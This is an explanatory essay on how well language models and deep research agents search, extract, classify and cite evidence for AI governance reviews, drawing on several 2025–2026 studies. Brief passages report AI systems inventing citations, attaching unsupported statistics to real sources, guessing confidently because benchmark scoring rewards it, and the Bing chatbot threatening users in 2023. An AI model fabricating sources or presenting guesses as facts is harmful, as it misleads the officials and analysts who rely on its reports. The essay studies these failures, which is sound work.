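# Can language models reliably synthesize research on AI governance and strategy?

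## What research synthesis in AI governance involves and what relying on it means

Research synthesis is finding, selecting, reading and weighing existing evidence to answer a question. AI governance research studies the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, think tanks and safety organizations need a lot of synthesis of this research, usually quickly, and they now give part of the work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, lists some of the uses under consideration: retrieving passages from a collection of policy documents, combining findings across reports, spotting gaps in the evidence, and helping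 with systematic reviews (reviews that follow a stated method of search and selection). The researchers also had models sort claims about policy reports into six grades of truthfulness, and overall accuracy was between 48 and 54 percent. This task is harder than judging claims true or false, and the models were baseline systems, which the researchers think might need modification and further testing before they can reliably support high-stakes policy work.

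### A ministry's question

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to require outside testing of powerful AI models before release. In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer examine the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

The ministry is invented, but the question is a current one in the UK. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no safety evidence before release. Eighteen days after it was published, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported his warning that tighter rules could make it harder to use leading systems built abroad. *UK cannot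 pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that he also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away.

An analyst who takes on the ministry's question starts with search, looking for documents in research databases and legal registers, on developers' websites and from think tanks. The next step is selection, which means deciding what counts as evidence, such as whether to accept a developer's own account of its tests or only an outsider's. Extraction means pulling particular facts out of the chosen documents, such as who tested which model, with what access, for how long, and what they found. In weighing, the analyst decides how much each finding should count and what to do where findings conflict. Synthesis in the strict sense ends there, but the ministry also wants forecasting: whether the rule would delay releases, whether developers would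 keep models out of the country, and how likely a serious incident is without the rule. Finally, it wants a recommendation, which combines those forecasts with a judgment about which risks and drawbacks to accept.

Even the early steps of a synthesis turn out differently when different experienced people do them. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, had two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, rerun the database searches of ten reviews of health treatments. The number of records one specialist retrieved differed from the original by more than 10 percent in 25 of 43 searches, and the other specialist's did in 21 of 43. Two other researchers then redid the meta-analyses, the calculations that pool several studies into one estimate. Eight of the ten failed to reproduce within 10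 percent, and five still failed after the team had resolved discrepancies in screening and data. A language model should therefore be compared with a human process whose results vary a good deal, even in medicine, where the databases are orderly and authors publish their search terms.

### Why the field is hard to synthesize

AI governance has much less of that order. First, its evidence goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can handle doubles about every seven months. At that pace, a figure from February would be too low by a factor of about 2.7 by December. A ministry that relied on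 a careful review from the previous winter would be regulating models that are no longer the most advanced.

Much of the evidence also appears outside journals. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9 percent were to preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. At a given length, business comments contained 83 percent fewer citations to research articles than to websites. An analyst who restricts the ministry's search to peer-reviewed work will therefore miss much of the evidence used in the debate, but including other sources means judging their quality without peer review as a guide.

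Then there is the matter of who supplies the facts. More than half of the 779 commenters whom Tran and colleagues checked for self-citation had cited their own organization's work at least once, and just 38 of them produced 54.8 percent of all such citations. The habit was not peculiar to industry. Developers do, however, control what outsiders can learn about their models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft, which never published an account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Outside testing does not entirely escape this control. For OpenAI's GPT-5, assessors who worked on the model before release did so under a confidentiality agreement and needed the company's approval to publish, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). (One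 of them, METR, did publish its full report.)

A source's interests are not always what one would guess. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). People also move between the camps. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, is a guide to implementing California's law on frontier AI, which leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and has public bodies verify them. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the guide wrong, but they belong in the weighing step and are easily lost when a tool extracts only the claims.

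Researchers are also divided by values. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on which risks are key, and that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. People even disagree about how much evidence a rule needs, and a literature search won't settle that question for the ministry. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in part because he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that setting the bar too high leads to neglect of the risks that are hardest to study, and that regulation should first aim to bring evidence to light.

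The ministry also has no long record of what happened when countries required outside testing of frontier models. The harms that worry people most have few or no precedents, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

### How a deep research agent does the work

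A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected calculating units. Its knowledge comes from training rather than from developers programming it in. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an immense quantity of text. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The resulting model composes text from learned patterns. On its own, it does not look anything up, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

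Deep research agents add the looking up. They are language models that repeatedly search the web, read pages and write a cited report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, give a compact formal description. The agent receives an objective $q$ and has three possible actions: search, fetch or stop. A search returns the top $k$ results, each consisting of a title, an address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent keeps choosing between them and so builds up a pool of evidence $\mathcal{D} = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$. When it stops, it generates the report

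$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the language model and $\theta$ its weights. Yu and colleagues judge $r$ on three things: factual grounding $G(r, \mathcal{D})$, consistency across sources $C(r, \mathcal{D})$, and how completely it does the task, $U(r, q)$.

Checks for grounding and consistency compare the report with the pool of sources the agent happened to fetch. If the ministry's agent read only developers' pages and concluded that voluntary testing works well, the report could be perfectly grounded and consistent but still badly wrong. The model can also fill gaps in the pool with something plausible from its training, which Yu and colleagues call synthesis hallucination.

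They ran two such agents on 100 research tasks each. Open Deep Research, using OpenAI's GPT-5, completed 44 tasks without an error of reasoning or synthesis. Its most common error, in 51 runs, was drifting from what the user had asked for. Step Deep Research, using the model Step-3.5-Flash, completed 13 without such an error and hallucinated in 80. GPT-5 graded the runs under human-designed instructions, and stronger models have since appeared, so the rates matter less than the fact that two agents with the same three actions failed in quite different ways.

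### Accuracy, reliability, checkability and trust

People who ask whether they can "trust" such a report tend to run four things together.

Accuracy is a property of a single claim, such as "Assessors saw early versions of GPT-5 before its release", which is either right or wrong. A report is reliable if it contains no error that would change its conclusion, and a system is reliable if it produces such reports consistently, across questions and repeated runs. Checkability depends on how much time, skill and access a reader needs to find out whether a claim is right. Trust is justified when the reader has good grounds for relying on the work, such as a measured record on similar tasks or a check of the report itself.

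Each can be present without the others. A claim about a developer's confidential test results may be accurate even though nobody at the ministry can check it. An official may trust a report because it reads well, and that trust is unjustified even if the report happens to be right.

Two agents can be equally accurate without being equally reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, one part of reliability, by running an agent several times on each task, taking its success rate $\hat{p}$ on that task, and averaging $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both are 50 percent accurate, but a ministry could learn which tasks to use the consistent one for. Across 15 models and two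 general agent benchmarks (neither about policy), Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which in their definition also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success.

The longer a report is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose a report on pre-release testing contains 100 independent claims, each 98 percent likely to be right, which is generous given the measured error rates for citations. The expected number of errors is $100 \times 0.02 = 2$, and the chance of no errors is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, or about one in eight. For an even chance of no errors, each claim would have to be 99.3 percent likely to be right.

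Errors in real reports are correlated. If the agent misreads one source and draws ten claims from it, the ten tend to be wrong together. The expected number of errors is still two, but more reports have none and the rest have more on average.

### Why only some errors change the conclusion

The ministry needs the right answer on outside testing, and most errors in a report do not affect that answer. The medical evidence is reassuring. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of methods research, describes a study in which a statistician checked 42 systematic reviews and found errors in half of them. All the data-handling errors changed the summary results, but none changed a review's conclusions. In Hamilton and colleagues' replications, only one of the ten pooled estimates changed direction or statistical significance, and that difference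 disappeared once the replicators could compare their work with the original and correct it.

It is doubtful how far this reassurance applies to AI governance. A meta-analysis averages over several studies, which reduces the effect of one bad number, but a single error can defeat an argument for or against a testing rule. Suppose the recommendation rests on ten of the report's 100 claims, and an error in any of the ten would overturn it. If each claim has an independent 98 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 82 percent. A wrong publication date elsewhere in the report would not affect the recommendation. But if the report wrongly states that outside testers can already publish whatever they find, the case for a legal requirement looks much weaker than it is. Missing a source can do the same damage, and checking all 100 claims would not reveal the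 omission.

In records of agents' runs, the damage tends to start when an agent treats a guess as a fact. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 runs on search tasks with known answers, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted a step as an error only if the agent committed to an unsupported or mistaken judgment, or built on one, in a way that affected the path to its answer. They did not count failed searches or tentative ideas. By that standard, 67.7 percent of all runs contained at least one error, as did 36.9 percent of the runs that ended in the right answer. Gaps in evidence were the most common fault, but runs with rarer faults, such as skipping a check or settling on an early candidate, were more likely to fail.

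Average accuracy does not show any of this, or how much the consequences of errors differ. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. For the ministry, a catastrophic failure would be a confident recommendation based on one bad premise in an otherwise accurate report.

### Three degrees of delegation

How much this matters depends on which work the ministry hands to the model. In assistance, the analyst still does the synthesis and uses the model for bounded jobs, such as suggesting search terms or summarizing a document that the analyst also reads. In delegation with review, the model carries out a whole step or writes the whole report, and a competent person checks the output against the sources before anyone relies on it. In delegation without review, the ministry uses the output in its decision without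 that check. If an official reads the finished text for sense and tone but opens none of the sources, that is still delegation without review, even if the ministry calls it a review.

Tran and colleagues' own method is an example of delegation with review working well. Their rules had left 2,714 citations unclassified, so they had the model Claude Opus 5 search the web for each one, identify the source, assign it to a category and state its confidence. They kept the 1,355 answers that the model marked as high-confidence and coded the rest by hand. They then checked a random sample of 623 of the kept answers and found that 620 were right. Because the sample was random, this result is also a good reason to trust the 732 answers that nobody checked.

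That worked because there were many similar answers and a person could compare each with its source. Search and extraction for the ministry are much the same, but the recommendation is a single answer that rests partly on forecasts and values. If the ministry adopts the rule, it will never observe what would have happened without it. People disagree about whether anyone should delegate this kind of work.

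## Finding sources and extracting evidence from them

That disagreement is mostly about recommendations. Search and extraction are easier to judge, because a person can check whether the model found a relevant document and copied a figure correctly. Most of the measurements come from medicine, but there is good evidence from AI governance itself on one task, sorting documents into categories.

### Coverage, recall and precision

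Let $R$ be the set of documents relevant to a question and $S$ the set that a search returns. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose 40 documents are relevant to the ministry's question about outside testing, and a search returns 200 documents, including 30 of those 40. Recall is 30/40, or 75 percent. Precision is 30/200, or 15 percent, so the analyst has to read six or seven documents to find each useful one. A broader search would usually raise recall and lower precision.

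Coverage is the share of relevant sources or findings that the finished review includes. If 40 sources are relevant and the analyst finds 30 of them but uses only 20 in the review, coverage is 50 percent.

An analyst notices low precision because it wastes time, but can't detect low recall from the review alone. Suppose the ministry's review describes all 20 of its sources correctly. If the 20 it missed are the ones in which outside testers complain about too little time or access, every sentence will be accurate, but the ministry will still get too favorable a view of voluntary testing. Omissions that follow a pattern like this are more likely to change a review's conclusion than random ones. A review that misses half the relevant sources at random will often reach the same conclusion as a complete one, but with less certainty.

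Recall and coverage are hard to measure because nobody has the full list $R$. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as a finished review by human experts, a checklist drawn from a reference work, or a second person's search. How their results should be interpreted depends on which substitute they use.

### Two reviews of the same question

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run in early 2024 by the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a government unit. Two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects UK growth and productivity. Both had about two years at the organization and got the same briefing, search terms and inclusion criteria. One used Google and Google Scholar. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to select and summarize them, and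 Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with the writing. Those tools are now several generations old, so the study's timings are out of date.

| Phase | AI-assisted (hours) | Human only (hours) | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 16 | 23 | 7 fewer |
| Selection | 14 | 10 | 4 more |
| Analysis | 15 | 34 | 19 fewer |
| Synthesis | 18.5 | 32.5 | 14 fewer |
| Revisions | 27 | 18.25 | 8.75 more |
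| Total | 90.5 | 117.75 | 27.25 fewer |

The AI-assisted review took 23 percent less time. The biggest saving was in analysis. Revisions used up some of that saved time because the government departments that ordered the reviews thought the AI-assisted first draft was weaker. Egan and colleagues judged the finished versions similar in quality.

However, the two reviews had only four studies in common. The human-only review used 20 studies and the AI-assisted review used 22.

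The AI tools did not find 16 of the 20 studies on the human's list, and the human did not find 18 of the 22 on the tools' list. Counting either figure as misses means treating the other list as $R$. Egan and colleagues found both lists credible. They attributed the difference to how the search tools rank papers, the researchers' own judgement, and a broad topic with only two weeks for scanning. When they typed one question into both Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no paper in common. Without a second human-only review, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the person. The person could matter, since Hamilton and colleagues' information specialists often got different results when they ran searches that the original reviewers had already written down.

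The low overlap limits how much of the literature either review could have covered. If all 38 studies were relevant, the human-only review covered at most 53 percent of the relevant literature (20/38) and the AI-assisted review at most 58 percent (22/38). The true figures were probably lower. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same formula here gives $20 \times 22 / 4 = 110$ relevant studies, which would mean each review covered about a fifth of them. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the searches were independent and that every study was equally easy to find, and neither assumption holds. Still, someone who read only one of the reviews would have had no indication that it missed so many studies.

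Each review listed six ways in which technology affects growth. Despite the missing studies, Egan and colleagues judged four of the six to be thematically similar, along with two of the three conclusions. But the themes are broad enough to include different findings. Under "cost barriers", for example, the human-only review found that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower fixed costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. An official deciding which firms to subsidize would learn rather different things from the two reviews.

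### A pilot inside a government research service

*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that was closer to everyday policy work. It took place at Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that writes quick evidence reviews for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers used AI tools on 19 outputs, 15 of which were rapid reviews with six days of research each. The tools were a general chat tool built on models such as GPT-4, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and a text-mining program for systematic reviews. The team tried the text-mining program on very few outputs and struggled to fit it into its existing process.

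For each output, the researchers recorded where they had used the tool and commented on its quality, validity, relevance, verifiability and speed. They used the chat tool mostly at the start, to clarify the question (nine mentions) and learn about the topic (eight). The research assistant was also useful for literature search and screening (seven mentions each). Every tool was less helpful for judging the quality of sources or for writing.

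Across all five criteria, 34 percent of the comments on the tools were positive, 20 percent negative and 46 percent mixed. Speed drew more positive comments (44 percent) than negative ones (6 percent), but quality drew more negative comments (28 percent) than positive ones (22 percent). On a chart of ease of use against usefulness, the researchers rated the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 queries, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three.

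These are users' impressions. The pilot had no parallel reviews without AI and no count of what the tools missed. It also barred researchers from uploading documents or having AI write text for the reviews, so it is weak evidence about extraction and drafting, the stages where the Behavioural Insights Team saved the most time.

The research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. This leaves systematic gaps in its coverage, which can change the answer when a foreign ministry wants to know about other parts of the world.

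The technology was also improving quickly. Avis and colleagues describe how two researchers, Haman and Školník, reversed their advice on using ChatGPT for research. In 2023 the pair asked it for a literature review and firmly recommended against using it after finding that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. Two years later they repeated the experiment with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was very effective at finding real and influential papers, and they strongly recommended it. The second test is good evidence that such a tool can find well-known literature, but weaker evidence that it can find most of the relevant work, especially in AI governance, where much of the useful material is recent, little cited or published outside journals.

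### Screening and extraction in medical reviews

Medicine has many finished systematic reviews that can stand in for $R$. In comparisons published up to early 2025, mostly in health, searches designed by language models missed most of the relevant studies. The models were better at extracting evidence, particularly simple facts such as a study's year or number of participants.

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a more recent and much larger evaluation, a blinded two-year programme that compared AI systems working under expert oversight with completed human reviews. The programme covered 20,594 titles and abstracts, 2,066 full papers and 51,352 extracted data points.

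Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records it rejects. For titles and abstracts, the systems reached what the researchers call a practical sensitivity of 89 to 98 percent, with specificity of 68 to 89 percent. For full papers, sensitivity was at least 99 percent, but specificity was only 6 to 22 percent. The systems missed few relevant full papers largely because they rejected few papers at all. The researchers deliberately tuned them this way, which is sensible when missing a study is worse than reading an unnecessary one, but a person still has to reject most of the irrelevant full papers.

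Extraction went better. Median accuracy was 100 percent and median completeness was 92 percent, so the errors were mainly omissions. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. A review that tends to omit non-significant findings will make treatments look better than they are, even if every number in it is right.

Language models will probably extract information less accurately from AI governance documents than from clinical trial reports. Trial reports have a standard layout, and reviewers decide beforehand exactly which variables they want. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures for reducing AI risks from 13 documents, including a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US government risk framework. They tried using language models for the extraction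 and compared the output with an author's manual work. The models sometimes made up measures, merged separate ones or left some out, so people did the extraction. The task is probably difficult partly because it takes judgement to decide where one governance measure ends and the next begins, while a trial's number of participants is a single figure. The models were more useful for suggesting a category for each measure, which an author could then accept or change.

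### What deep research agents leave out

Checking a report's claims does not reveal what it omits, so in *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a separate test for omissions, using Wikipedia as a stand-in for $R$. They started with 48 topics across 24 domains, followed links outward for up to three steps, and had Claude Opus 4.8 choose sets of ten related branches, which gave 144 research tasks. Each link in a set became a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked things.

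The agents saw only a research question in ordinary language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then marked their reports against the hidden criteria, 44,102 in all. For each task, breadth $B$ measures how well the report covers the ten branches, and depth $D$ measures how far it follows chains of connected facts. Overall coverage is $\sqrt{BD}$, so a report can't make up for a very low score on one with a high score on the other.

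Claude Opus 5 with web search scored highest of the 16 agents, averaging 57.04 percent. Grok 4.5 came next at 50.98 percent, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.45 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored near its average in the domains closest to AI governance, with 56.2 percent in politics and 57.3 percent in crime and law.

Some criteria cover minor details, so the best agent's score doesn't mean it missed 43 percent of what mattered. In a task on the origins of the "roguelike" genre of video games, one criterion was whether the report mentioned that a game called Hack was later adapted for other platforms, which a sensible writer might leave out. Scores also depend on which model draws up the checklist. When Huang and colleagues had a different model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the reference material for ten cases, Claude Opus 5 still came first of the four agents they compared, but its average fell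 from 56.84 to 40.20 percent. The ranking of agents is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Huang and colleagues' findings on where knowledge gets lost are more useful for the ministry. On 24 tasks, they applied the criteria first to the material that seven models had retrieved and then to the finished reports. The reports failed to fully meet 47 percent of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met. Facts further from the main topic were lost most often: Qwen3.8 Max, the model that retained the most, kept 88.1 percent of those one link away and 45.8 percent of those three links away. The reports were short, so some loss was inevitable, but a reader who sees only the report cannot tell whether the agent never found a fact or found it and left it out.

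Coverage also depends on how much work the agent does. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.43 percent in the researchers' own setup, with about ten searches of a Wikipedia snapshot and reports of about 1,400 words. The same model scored 57.11 percent in LangChain's Open Deep Research, a program that made about 134 web searches per task and produced reports of about 7,100 words.

Agents with similar scores may cover different parts of a subject. In their reports on the history of the temperance movement, o3 Deep Research scored 39.37 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.79 percent, but they emphasized different branches of the subject. Someone who read both reports would probably have learned much more than from either one alone.

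### Classifying governance documents and company disclosures

In classification, the model gets a fixed list of categories and a text that someone has already found. It therefore doesn't have to search, and deciding what to extract is much easier. AI governance researchers have used models to classify texts on a large scale and have compared the models with people.

Such comparisons need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. The usual one is Cohen's kappa,

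$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a model each read 100 company statements and each mark 50 as acknowledging an AI risk. They agree on 80 statements. By chance they would agree on about half, since $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Now suppose acknowledgements are rare, and the person and the model each mark only ten statements, with no overlap. They still agree on the 80 that both left unmarked, but $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so $\kappa$ is about $-0.11$, meaning they agree less often than expected by chance.

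Kappa can also understate agreement when one category dominates. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, two coders made the same choice for 91 percent of incidents in a preliminary screen, yet kappa was only 0.47. It is best to look at both numbers.

The most thorough direct test comes from the same MIT group that had trouble with extraction. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 of the world's largest companies to see which of 24 AI risks each acknowledges in public. Keyword searches of the companies' documents yielded 7,085 passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then classified each passage by which risk, if any, the company acknowledged in it.

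To check GPT-5.2's labels, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. To measure agreement on which risks a passage acknowledged, the team used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number that either of them used. It averaged 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person and 0.48 to 0.64 between two people. On this task, GPT-5.2 agreed with human coders at least as well as they agreed with each other.

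This is strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the model was more accurate than a careful expert. People interpret the same text differently, so a model whose reading is close to the average can agree with each person more than they agree with one another. A human reviewer also went through the evidence before deciding whether each company acknowledged each risk.

The study's main finding also depends on recall. Saeri and colleagues report that 32 percent of the 100 largest companies did not acknowledge any AI risk, and every document they missed could push that number up. After a systematic search of company websites, they used agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to look for more documents, and these agents contributed 82 of the final 539. A model also helped to screen the search results. Its recommendations matched 80 percent of 86 human decisions, but a person made the final choice on each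 document. The team then invited companies to submit corrections, and 16 replied. These steps could not recover a passage that discusses a risk without using any of the 165 search terms, because that passage never reached the model.

Checking whether models agree with each other does not replace checking them against human coders. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), which classifies the instructions that software projects write for AI agents, found kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 between models but 0.46 to 0.52 between models and human coders.

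A larger project on governance documents shows what can go wrong when a model's work is checked too little. Researchers at MIT worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents by the risks they cover. In the preliminary findings, "governance failure" was among the three most covered risks.

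The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the project's public website, warns against relying on that finding because the model did not understand "governance failure" well enough. The mistake is understandable because a law that sets up a regulator is about governance, while the category is for the risk that such arrangements fail. Mistakes of this kind don't average out over a thousand documents, since the model can make the same one every time.

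Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, have already used the classifications for 684 US federal documents. They compared the coverage of each sector with 272 experts' ratings of its vulnerability, and conclude that finance and healthcare get comparatively little attention given how vulnerable the experts think they are. Their scoring rules address the earlier confusion, since a document that only describes governance structures does not count as covering governance failure. But they too list governance among the better-covered risks, and the model may not have followed the rule. The MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working to validate the classifications systematically and was relying on spot-checks in the meantime.

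The original comparison used only six documents, so a misunderstanding of any of the 24 risk categories could show up at most six times. Tran and colleagues checked 623 of their model's answers, though their set of categories was simpler.

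## Citations that are invented or do not support the claim

Tran and colleagues could check their model's answers because a person could open the source behind each one. Citations should allow the same check for a whole report. If the ministry's agent writes that outside testers had three weeks with a model, an official should be able to follow the citation and find out whether that is true. This can fail in four ways, and a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

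### Four failures

The best-known failure is the fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists the case among several incidents, along with the withdrawal of a conference paper in which reviewers had found AI-generated references.

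A citation can also be garbled, meaning the source is real but the details are wrong. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked every statute section the models cited against the statute book. Of the 19,815 citations to sections that do not exist, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and 3,606 named a real law but a section it does not have. A reader can often correct a garbled citation, though it takes time. If the wrong section number happens to exist, it leads the reader to the wrong rule.

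An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not back the claim attached to it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* that one research program, TrajectoryKit, repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. The mismatch can be harder to notice when a text changes over time. In one of the Thai cases, a woman died without closer relatives and her sister claimed a social security payment. The court refused in 2014 because the law did not list siblings as heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads today's text will get the case wrong even though it cites the right section. AI bills go through many drafts, so an agent could easily cite an early draft for a duty that the final law dropped.

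Finally, a citation can support its claim and still mislead if the source is unrepresentative. If an agent cites the one satisfied outside tester and omits five who complained, checking that citation alone won't reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues counted neglected contradictions and one-sided sourcing together, and found them in 10 of 100 Open Deep Research runs and 23 of 100 Step Deep Research runs. Nine of those 10 Open Deep Research runs also contained claims that the retrieved evidence didn't support, compared with 25 of all 100 Open Deep Research runs. The grader worked from records of the runs, so it would have had trouble detecting conflicts with sources the agent never found.

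### Why models invent references

A model can learn the format of a reference from millions of examples, such as surnames first and then a year. But the content is almost arbitrary. A model can't work out from a rule which year a particular think tank published a particular report, so it has to have memorized the year.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a model trained to predict text has a minimum error rate on facts that follow no pattern. That minimum is roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The same problem probably affects much of the AI governance literature, because it includes many reports that a small organization posted once and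 few people cited.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should guess even when $p$ is 0.05. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth, on average,

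$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 20 percent sure loses 2.2 points on average by guessing.

Invented references look convincing because the model produces the most likely-looking reference for the claim, so the title fits the topic and the authors may well be people who work on it. Fabrication is not inevitable, since a model can always leave the reference out.

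### What web search fixes

Search makes it much easier to cite real reports, because the agent can copy the title and address from the results instead of recalling them. This only helps if the model searches. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models in the Thai test invented few or no citations. Several small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) rarely or never used the tool, and some of them still invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

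Even products that do search produce some invented links. In a study from April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested 23,269 links from ten products by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answering the same set of research questions. They used software to request each page and, if it failed to load, to look for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as stale (a real page that had gone offline) if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

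By this test, between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of each product's links were invented, and between 5.4 and 18.5 percent were dead, whether invented or not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest rate of invented links, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest. For four OpenAI models with search, every dead link was invented, which suggests that the models composed some addresses instead of copying them.

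Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, while models that do a single search invented 4.8 percent. But they tested only two deep research agents, and Gemini supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent of its links, a lower rate than most of the simpler products. The difference therefore seems to depend more on how a company built its product than on deep research itself.

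The test is also crude. It counts a real page that nobody archived as invented, which raises the rate. But it leaves out pages that blocked the software, and some of those may have been dead, which would lower the rate. Rao and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds, but the error could go either way. The test passes any working link, even if the page is irrelevant.

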